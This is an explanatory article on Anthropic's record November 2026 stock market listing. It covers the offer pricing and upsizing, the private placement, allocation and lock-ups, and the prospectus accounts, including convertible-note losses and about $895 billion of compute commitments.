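# Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026: the first-day surge and the fall that followed

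## What happened when Anthropic went public?

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude artificial intelligence models, first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. This initial public offering (IPO) was the largest on record. Mary Cunningham's *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June. Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on Thursday 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). On Friday they lost most of the remaining gain. On Tuesday 24 November they traded below $83 for the first time, falling as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic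 ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026).

### The company before the listing

Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now president, founded Anthropic in 2021 with five other former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Fortune reported that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

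Anthropic sells access to Claude, a large language model that answers questions, drafts documents, writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. Individuals and firms can subscribe, while developers who build Claude into their own products pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. Anthropic offers a general chat service, Claude Code for programming, and Cowork for other office work. Customers can also use the models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

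Anthropic is much better established with businesses than with the public. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that only 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. On its website for the offering, Anthropic said that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the preceding twelve months, over twelve times as many as a year earlier. The drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG each had a chapter in Anthropic's video for investors.

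Before the listing, Anthropic raised money privately by selling new shares to investors of its choosing in funding rounds, which are customarily labeled with letters. The share price in each round implied a value for the whole company. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, put that value at $183 billion as recently as December 2025. Quartz (2026) reported that it had reached $380 billion by February 2026, when the company closed its Series G round.

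On 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H round, led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of this, including $5 billion from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. The chipmakers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part, so several of the company's backers were also its suppliers. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion earlier that month. The round valued the company at $965 billion "post-money", which includes the new cash. Investors therefore valued the existing business at $900 billion, and their $65 billion bought them about 6.7% of the company.

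### Why the company listed

Four days later, on 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had sent a confidential draft of its share-sale documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. It did not give a motive. Anthropic wrote that the filing "gives us the option to go public" and that its decision would depend on market conditions and other factors.

At a Bloomberg technology conference that Thursday, Daniela Amodei gave a reason for AI companies to go public. She said that training models and then running them for customers carries "a really big upfront cost", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*. She guessed that the handful of companies working at the frontier would need access to capital over time, and called the public market "very well suited to that".

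She was speaking a week after the company had raised $65 billion without a public market, so the argument only works if its future bills are much larger than its past ones, and they appear to be. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's October review of the public filing, put the money raised to date at $141 billion, with $131 billion still on hand, against commitments of roughly $800 billion to buy computing power. Alphabet, Google's parent, had given an example of how much a listed company can seek to raise when it announced plans, the day before Amodei spoke, for $84.75 billion in equity, more than the whole of Series H.

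Anthropic may also have had a competitive motive. Amodei declined to comment when asked whether the company was racing to be the first AI company to hold an IPO. Garfinkle thought the answer was fairly clear, and took Anthropic's decision to publicise a confidential filing as a signal that it meant to reach the market before OpenAI. A listing also gives staff and early investors a market for their shares. Anthropic wrote its October filing so that some existing shareholders could sell in the offering itself, with none of that money going to the company.

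Dario Amodei spoke at the Nasdaq before ringing the opening bell on the first day of trading. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he said the listing "puts the company in a stronger financial position" and that this strengthened its resolve "to do the right thing".

### How an IPO works

Anthropic took a little under six months to go from the confidential draft to the first trade. The stages are much the same for any large US company.

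A company may first send draft documents to the SEC without publishing them. SEC staff review the drafts and send back questions, often over several rounds. At this point the company has not committed to anything. Garfinkle, who edits a newsletter on private investment, wrote that she had seen many confidential filings go nowhere, sometimes without the public ever hearing that they were withdrawn.

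If the company decides to go ahead, it publicly files the registration statement, Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, a legal document that describes the business and its risks to buyers. Anthropic filed on 26 October. The cover had blanks for the price and the number of shares, which a company normally settles later and adds by amendment. Nobody may buy the shares until the registration takes effect. The SEC reviews the company's disclosures, and the cover carries the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares.

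Next comes the roadshow, a week or two of meetings in which executives present the company to fund managers. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, by the software firm AllMind, explains that the company must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before the roadshow starts. Anthropic's could therefore begin no earlier than 10 November, eight days before it set the price. Anthropic also put a roadshow video online, with chapters on its approach to computing power, its safety research and its financial model.

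The underwriters are the banks that run the sale. They set the offer price with the company, buy the shares and resell them to investors. Anthropic's underwriters included Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. During the roadshow, underwriters build an order book, a running list of how many shares each investor has asked for and, in some cases, the highest price they will pay. The orders are not binding, and investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order may ask for more shares than they want, but the book is still the banks' best evidence of demand at each price.

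The company and its underwriters usually agree on a single offer price the evening before trading starts. The underwriters decide which investors get shares and how many. They buy the shares from the company at a discount, sell them to investors at the full offer price, and keep the difference as their fee.

The next morning the exchange holds an opening auction. It gathers orders to buy and sell, then works out the one price at which the most shares can change hands. Every order that the exchange matches in the auction trades at that price, whatever the offer price was the night before. Ordinary trading follows until four in the afternoon, when another auction sets the closing price. (Bankers also speak of the "closing" of the offering itself, which comes a day or two afterwards, when the underwriters hand over the money and receive the shares.)

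### A hundred shares at $10

An invented example helps distinguish the three prices. Alder Bakery's founders and early backers hold all 400 of its shares. The company decides to sell 100 new shares to the public. Investors ask for 300, so many get fewer than they wanted. The underwriters set the offer price at $10 and take a discount of 50 cents a share, so the bakery receives $950.

By morning some of the people who got shares would like to sell at a profit, and some who went short would like to buy. The exchange lines up their orders:

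| Price | Shares that holders would sell | Shares that buyers would take | Shares that could change hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| $12 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| $13 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $14 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The bakery's stock opens at $13 because more shares can trade at that price than at any other. Only 30 of its 500 shares have changed hands to set that price. During the day more holders decide to sell, there are fewer buyers, and the stock closes at $11.

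Newspapers will report that the bakery rose 10% on its first day, because first-day returns are usually measured from the offer price to the first close. Someone who bought in the IPO has made $1 a share, but someone who bought in the opening auction has lost $2 a share, or about 15%. The bakery would still have its $950 if the shares had closed at $20 or $5, because after the offering investors are trading with each other.

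Anthropic's offer price was $83. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed on Thursday at $97.17, which left a buyer at the offer price up 17% and a buyer at the opening price down 13%. By the close on Tuesday 24 November, the offer-price buyer had lost about 1% and the opening-price buyer about 27%.

A few more terms recur in any account of a listing, and the bakery will do for these too.

- The float is the number of shares that are free to trade, here the 100 that the public bought.
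- Market value is the share price times the number of shares: $11 times 500, or $5,500.
- Fully diluted market value also counts shares that the company owes under options and similar rights, so if the bakery's staff hold options on 50 more shares, the figure is $6,050.
- An over-allotment option, or greenshoe, gives the underwriters the right to buy extra shares at the offer price after trading starts, less their usual discount; by custom the extra is up to 15% of the offering, which for the bakery means 15 shares.
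- A lock-up is an agreement under which existing holders, such as the owners of the bakery's other 400 shares, may not sell for a set time after the IPO, often about six months.

Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading as an exception to the lock-up, NPR reported.

The use of two measures of market value causes the most confusion in coverage of Anthropic. The share price fell 34% in four trading days, from Thursday's high of $114.99 to Tuesday's low of $75.61, but the reported market values fell by about half. CBS News gave a fully diluted value of more than $2 trillion at the high, while *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) gave an undiluted value of $999.5 billion at the low. Dividing $999.5 billion by $75.61 gives about 13.2 billion shares, and on that count Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion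 at its peak.

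## How was the offering put together, and who bought and sold?

Anthropic's IPO was the largest on record at $81.3 billion, and it grew to $93.5 billion when the underwriters later bought extra shares. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. Of the combined $119.5 billion, nearly $2 billion went to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who sold some of their own shares. Anthropic received the rest, less fees.

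### From a blank cover to a price

Anthropic had not set a price or a number of shares when it sent the SEC its confidential draft filing on 1 June. By August, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*, the company was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the IPO and considering longer lock-ups than usual.

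The cover of the public S-1 still had blanks in October. When it opened its roadshow on 10 November, Anthropic (2026) proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave the same terms. The next evening, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and a larger offering of 980 million shares.

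| Date in 2026 | Step | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft | Not set | Not set |
| 26 October | Public S-1 | Not set | Not set |
| 2 November | First amendment | Not set | Not set |
| 10 November | Second amendment, start of roadshow | 825 million | $70 to $78 |
| 17 November | Third amendment | 825 million | $70 to $78 |
| 18 November | Pricing | 980 million | $83 |
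| 20 November | Closing, with the extra shares | 1,127 million | $83 |

### Why both the price and the size rose

Two days into the roadshow, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic proposed to sell, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* that orders were close to seven times the supply by the following Monday. Some single orders were for $10 billion or more. On Tuesday 17 November, a few hours before the order book closed, Anthropic was telling investors to expect a price at the top of the range or above it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026). In *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, Ehsan (2026)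 put the final total at nearly $500 billion.

These figures overstate demand, as Ehsan warned, because investors padded their orders. In the extreme case, if every investor expected to get a sixth of its order and so asked for six times what it wanted, orders for six times the shares on offer would mean that real demand only just matched supply. But SpaceX's investors had the same reason to pad their orders in June, and Anthropic's book was filling faster than SpaceX's had.

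Anthropic had more orders than shares to sell, so it set the price 6% above the top of the range and increased the number of shares by 19%. The base offering, which excludes the over-allotment option, raised $17 billion more than the original number of shares would have at the top of the range. About $4 billion of that came from charging $5 more for each of the first 825 million shares, and about $13 billion came from selling another 155 million.

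Securities law may explain why Anthropic added no more than 155 million shares. Under the SEC's Rule 462(b), a company can register more shares at the last minute, on a short form that takes effect immediately, if they are worth no more than 20% of the maximum offering it has already registered. Anthropic used this form on 18 November. Its earlier terms allowed for up to 948.75 million shares, including the over-allotment option, at up to $78 each, or $74 billion in total. A fifth of that is $14.80 billion. Including the enlarged option, Anthropic added 178.25 million shares, worth $14.79 billion at $83 each. If it had registered the top of its original terms, as companies usually do, the increase was almost exactly the largest the short form permits.

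Anthropic could still have tried a higher price. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, estimated that it gave up about $20 billion by charging only $83 a share (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*). The usual way to calculate this "money left on the table" is to multiply the first-day gain per share, here $14.17, by the number of shares sold. That gives $16 billion for the 1,127 million shares in the IPO, or $20.4 billion with the private placement included, which is close to Ritter's figure.

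The estimate depends heavily on which day's price is used. With the closing price from Tuesday 24 November, the same multiplication would show Anthropic overcharging its investors by $1.6 billion. The banks also had reason to be careful on the evening they set the price. The Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies had fallen 13% since early October, according to the Financial Times, cited by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*.

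### How much money, and who received it

News reports gave at least five different totals for the offering, from $68 billion upwards, because they counted different sets of shares, all valued at $83 each. The final share counts come from the closing announcement by Anthropic (2026).

| What the total counts | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| The IPO as first proposed | 825 million | $68.5 billion |
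| The IPO as priced on 18 November | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| The extra shares alone | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| The IPO with the extra shares | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| The private placement alone | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| The IPO as priced, plus the private placement | 1,293 million | $107.3 billion |
| Everything | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

The extra shares are those in the over-allotment option. The underwriters had 30 days to use it and had used all of it by the time the offering closed on 20 November, the second day of trading. (The option also gives them a way to support a falling share price, which matters for the second week of trading.)

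SpaceX's IPO in June raised $75 billion, or $86.2 billion with its own extra shares, so Anthropic's was about 8% larger with or without them. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* cites a slightly lower CNBC total for SpaceX, $85.7 billion, which is probably the same sum after costs. SpaceX had the higher valuation at its offer price, $1.77 trillion against about $1.49 trillion for Anthropic, fully diluted.

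The co-founders sold 23,648,646 shares in the IPO and received $1.96 billion before fees, an average of $280 million each. Before the offering price rose, *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) put their sale at $1.75 billion, the value of the same shares at $74, the middle of the range. They seem to have chosen the dollar amount first and calculated the number of shares from it. The higher price brought them another $213 million. They did not sell more shares when the offering grew, as Anthropic issued all 155 million additional shares and all 147 million in the option.

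Anthropic itself received $91.6 billion from the IPO and $26 billion from the private placement. It expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

Anthropic needs that money mainly for computing power. Together with the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted in October, it would give the company about $248 billion, less than a third of the roughly $800 billion it has promised to spend. The payments are due over several years, and Anthropic will need to cover much of the rest from revenue, borrowing or further share sales.

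### The seven companies in the private placement

The buyers were the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron; the cloud providers Google and Microsoft; and a subsidiary of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Amazon, already a large shareholder, was not among them.

Google and Nvidia bought most of the $26 billion placement, at about $10 billion each. Broadcom bought about $1 billion, which leaves roughly $5 billion for the other four buyers. All seven paid $83 a share, the same price as the public, and the sale depended on the IPO going through, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

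The companies had agreed to spend a fixed $26 billion, so the number of shares they would get depended on the offer price. They received 313 million shares at $83, rather than the 371 million they would have received at $70, so Anthropic gave up a smaller part of the company for the same money.

They received Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the Class A stock sold to the public but generally no vote. It usually converts to Class A when the holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic did not register this sale with the SEC, so the law limits how soon holders can resell the shares.

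Google's $10 billion purchase partly brought forward money it had already conditionally promised. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Zinner reported that the purchase cut that to $10 billion. Anthropic got cash in place of a conditional promise, but the most it could expect from Google stayed about the same.

The placement is also weaker evidence that $83 was a good price than the public orders are. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered to lend the company money to help pay for it, so Broadcom can profit from Anthropic's spending even if Anthropic's shares lose value.

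### Who got shares in the IPO

About 1,200 institutions, such as fund managers and pension funds, placed orders, and more than half of them received no shares. In SpaceX's offering, only about a third of investors had received none. These figures are from Bloomberg, as cited in CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026). The underwriters strongly favoured American institutions. Christophe Pouchoy, who manages a technology fund at the French firm La Financière de l'Echiquier, said the great majority of European investors had received no shares.

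Anthropic also set aside part of the offering for retail investors, individuals who buy for themselves, usually through a broker. In late October it was considering giving them up to 20%, according to *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026). An analyst at the data firm PitchBook told Dina's outlet, The Next Web, that retail money was "less sensitive to price", which would make it useful to a company hoping to charge more for its shares.

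JPMorgan was to handle retail sales in the United States and Citigroup those abroad, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 卜's *复刻SpaceX认购热？*. The countries open to retail buyers included Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and parts of the European Economic Area. Some European retail investors could therefore apply for shares through a broker, although the offering excluded most European funds.

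Retail investors got about 15% of the shares, according to Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). For the base offering, that is 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion. Steven Quirk, an executive at the US retail broker Robinhood, said its customers had wanted far more than they received, though everyone who asked for shares got at least one.

If institutions took the other 85%, fewer than 600 of them shared about $69 billion of stock, an average of more than $115 million each. Most of the 1,200 could buy shares only on the exchange, once trading began.

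### What the banks earned

*Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the underwriters earned at least $550 million. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the lead banks, each agreed to buy 20.5% of the shares and earned $113 million. JPMorgan and Citigroup each agreed to buy 10% and earned an estimated $55 million. Matt Kennedy, a strategist at the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital, said the total was 30 to 40 times what a typical IPO generates.

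The fee was small, at 56 cents on each $83 share, or about 0.7% of the money raised. SpaceX paid almost the same rate.

The $550 million in fees covers only the base offering. The underwriters bought the extra shares at the same discount, which would raise their fees to about $632 million, above the $550.2 million that Visa paid in 2008, the largest sum Chittum cited. SpaceX's bill grew by the same proportion, from the $500 million in fees it disclosed on its base offering to the $575 million in combined costs it later reported, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026).

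### When the other shares can trade

The IPO put about 8.4% of Anthropic on the market, or 1.127 billion of its roughly 13.4 billion shares. Lock-up agreements keep nearly all the others from trading for now.

Anthropic's lock-up released existing holders' shares in stages, rather than all on a single day as many lock-ups do. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), by the fund manager Michael Kramer, gives the schedule from the final prospectus. The table adds each release to the shares sold in the IPO.

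| Date | Shares freed, up to | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1,127 million | 1,127 million |
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | 1,442 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 1,745 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2,048 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 2,401 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 2,754 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1,700 million | About 4,450 million |

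The first release let employees, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders sell shares on the first day of trading. Together they could sell shares equal to 28% of the IPO. Nobody outside the company yet knows how many they sold.

By 2 February the float could be almost two and a half times the size of the IPO. The release after the annual results would be larger than all the earlier ones combined. More shares will become free to trade about every two weeks after each earnings report, until none are restricted. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, more than the company has issued, because they include shares it may owe to staff and to holders of its convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into stock.

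Kramer argued that this much new supply could push the price down over the coming year. Whether it does depends on how many holders sell and whether buyers had already allowed for the extra shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that Anthropic listed the earliest resale dates in its amendment of 10 November. Buyers could have taken those dates into account, since they paid $83 or $111.50 a share more than a week later.

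## What did the accounts in the prospectus show?

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but its costs were slightly higher. Over the first nine months of the year, it lost about $1.3 billion on its operations but reported a net loss of $104 billion, mostly because debt that Amazon can convert into Anthropic shares had risen sharply in value. At the end of September, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had also signed contracts to spend about $895.4 billion in the years ahead, nearly all of it on computing power.

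The first public S-1, published on 26 October, included accounts only to the end of June. Anthropic added third-quarter accounts a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The 2026 figures are unaudited, as part-year accounts usually are.

### Revenue and operating results

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and gains or losses on financial items.

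| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.38 billion | – | – |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.73 billion | – | Loss of $1.67 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| Third quarter 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures for the last two quarters. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals (revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million) minus the second-quarter figures.

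Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year if it continued. But growth had slowed sharply in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, Amended*, part of a newsletter series on AI companies' filings, that this was the first quarter on record in which revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the quarter before.

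Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown in revenue growth. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At the old prices, revenue from the same usage would have grown by about 52%.

Mowshowitz put more weight on the competition. He thought Anthropic's models had for a time compared poorly with OpenAI's, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Falling behind on quality can hurt sales quickly. Models less than six months old brought in 80% of third-quarter revenue, according to a PitchBook analyst cited in EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026).

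### Why the third quarter made a loss

Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. The largest expense was computing power and infrastructure, at $9.86 billion. It rose by 77%, much faster than revenue, so computing costs increased from 48 cents per dollar of revenue to 58 cents.

That was still far better than about a year earlier. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on computing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), or about $2 for every dollar of revenue.

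Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to two items. One was $5.0 billion of computing power rented under short-term contracts. Anthropic rents extra capacity at short notice when demand exceeds what it has booked years ahead, and doing so "currently costs significantly more". Only the extra cost counts towards the loss, since Anthropic would also have had to pay for the same capacity under a long contract.

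Anthropic did not name the supplier, but it was probably SpaceX, which also rents out data centers. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The two sums are almost the same, though neither company has connected them.

The other item was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, an obligation Anthropic can meet with shares. Without these charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

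Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" operating margin, which leaves out the donation charges and the stock it gives staff as pay. The margin fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third, mainly because of the short-term computing. Adjusted profit still rose, from about $2.2 billion to about $2.5 billion.

### Why the net loss was $104 billion

The net loss also counts gains and losses from outside the company's operations.

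| First nine months of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | $1.3 billion |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | $94.3 billion |
| Other items, including tax | About $8.5 billion |
| Net loss | $104.0 billion |

Suppose Alder Bakery borrowed $100 from its flour supplier some years before its IPO, using a convertible note that the supplier could swap for 20 shares. When the shares are worth $5 each, the note is worth about $100. If they rise to $15, the note is worth $300, because the supplier could swap it for that much stock.

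If the bakery carries the note at fair value, meaning what it would fetch in a sale, the books change like this:

| Event | Value of the note | What the bakery records |
|---|---|---|
| It borrows $100 | $100 | Nothing |
| Its shares rise from $5 to $15 | $300 | A $200 loss |
| Its shares slip to $12 | $240 | A $60 gain |
| The supplier takes its 20 shares | $0 | Nothing further |

The bakery never pays out the $200. Its other shareholders do bear a cost, because the supplier ends up with $240 of stock that it bought for $100, and everyone else owns a smaller part of the bakery. But that cost comes from having raised money at a low price in the past, and is unrelated to whether the bakery makes money on bread.

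*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon, a supplier to Anthropic, lent it $6.2 billion on notes that convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion on 30 September, 21 times the original loan. Fair value is partly a matter of judgment, and Amazon valued the same notes at $146.2 billion on the same day (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At the offer price of $83, the shares would be worth $152.8 billion, more than either company's valuation.

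Only about a sixth of the notes converted at the listing, into 293 million shares, although some reports called the charge a one-off and Mowshowitz wrote before the listing that the notes were "already de facto converted". A cap on Amazon's ownership prevented the rest from converting, so they became "rollover notes", which will convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic must repay in cash any that are left when they mature.

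Until then, Anthropic will keep revaluing the remaining notes every quarter. They still represent 1.55 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price should change its net result by about $1.5 billion. If the shares end December at $83, Anthropic would record a further loss of about $19 billion on the notes. If they end the month below about $71, the September valuation, it would record a gain, so a fall in the share price could produce a large reported profit.

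### The $895 billion of commitments

In its October filing, Anthropic left blank the total for its compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing power and infrastructure in future years, so Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion was his own estimate. The amendment of 2 November gave the total as about $895.4 billion. That equals about 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $67.8 billion a year.

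The total had grown quickly. A confidential draft that Reuters saw in September mentioned at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

These are the largest contracts with published amounts:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion | Five years | Rent for chips, part of which Anthropic can defer |
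| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | From May 2026 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can leave after a serious breach, or drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

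The Google and Amazon terms come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Cape Fear Advisors took the Broadcom and Microsoft amounts from the final prospectus. The SpaceX amount comes from Reuters, as cited in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic also has contracts with smaller suppliers, such as the data center companies Lambda and Nscale.

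Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon their minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity. Sean adds that Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips that the company expects to need between 2028 and 2031.

Some payments on Anthropic's AI commitments run to 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, which would leave nothing for salaries or other expenses, so Anthropic must keep growing or spend its savings.

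About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 24% of the total, is in contracts that can be ended early or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or a site. For example, $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract lapses if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on a building. Under these conditions, Anthropic wouldn't have to pay for data centers that are never built, but it would have to find the computing power elsewhere, perhaps at short-term prices.

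The other $681.6 billion is firmer, though not all equally so. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracks $671.5 billion of Anthropic's contracts and marks $441.7 billion of them as non-cancelable. Anthropic can leave even the "non-cancelable" contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but it cannot leave because demand for Claude has fallen.

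The SpaceX contracts are the most flexible, and either company can end them by giving notice. At full delivery they would cost about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available, and could then give SpaceX notice. But SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, could give notice first. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that this could happen months before much of the replacement capacity arrives, since Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the conditional $213.8 billion before October 2027.

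Anthropic can defer up to $42 billion of the chip rent it owes Broadcom by issuing notes instead of paying cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The 9% interest is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. Deferring rent helps Anthropic through the years when its bills rise fastest, but makes the chips considerably more expensive.

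### Cash

At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion. It could borrow another $14.8 billion under a credit line, bringing the total to about $146.7 billion, a little over twice the commitments due in the following year. These accounts do not include the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic received from the IPO and the private placement, after fees and the co-founders' share, because both closed on 20 November.

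Anthropic's operations had also started to generate cash, bringing in $3.9 billion more than they used in the first half, according to EconoTimes, even though the company reported an operating loss. This can happen because some expenses, such as paying staff in stock, use no cash, and because customers may pay before Anthropic counts the money as revenue.

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was profitable and had spent very little of the money it had raised. He was right about the past, but most of the spending is still to come. Payments under the Microsoft contract, for example, began only in November. Operating cash flow also excludes most spending on equipment and buildings, and that spending may grow as Anthropic develops its own data center capacity.

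### Customers

More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Of these, more than 1,900 had brought in over $1 million and about 250 over $10 million. That is a broad base for such a young company, but the counts don't show how much Anthropic depends on its very largest customers.

Anthropic depends heavily on three partners to reach its customers. Sales through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of first-half revenue. These companies are also Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers, and they compete with it through their own AI models.

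At the end of September, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total as they had then. The company reported this as net revenue retention of about 900%, a measure that counts customers who have left as spending zero. For an established software company, 120% is a good result.

Total revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year. If Anthropic measured both over similar periods, roughly three-quarters of its revenue now comes from customers it had a year ago. Many of them pay for Claude by usage, so they could cut their spending as quickly as they raised it.

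Anthropic may also choose to give up revenue from customers who have broken its usage policy. It estimated that these customers accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

### Run-rate revenue

Before the filing, outsiders mostly had to judge Anthropic's size from its run-rate revenue, often calculated as the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Accounting rules do not define this measure, so companies can choose the period and what to include.

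A run rate understates the coming year's revenue if the company keeps growing, and overstates it if the latest month was unusually good.

The accounts support the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic announced in May. Its revenue for April to June, multiplied by four, comes to $46.2 billion. The two figures should be close because May is the middle month of that quarter.
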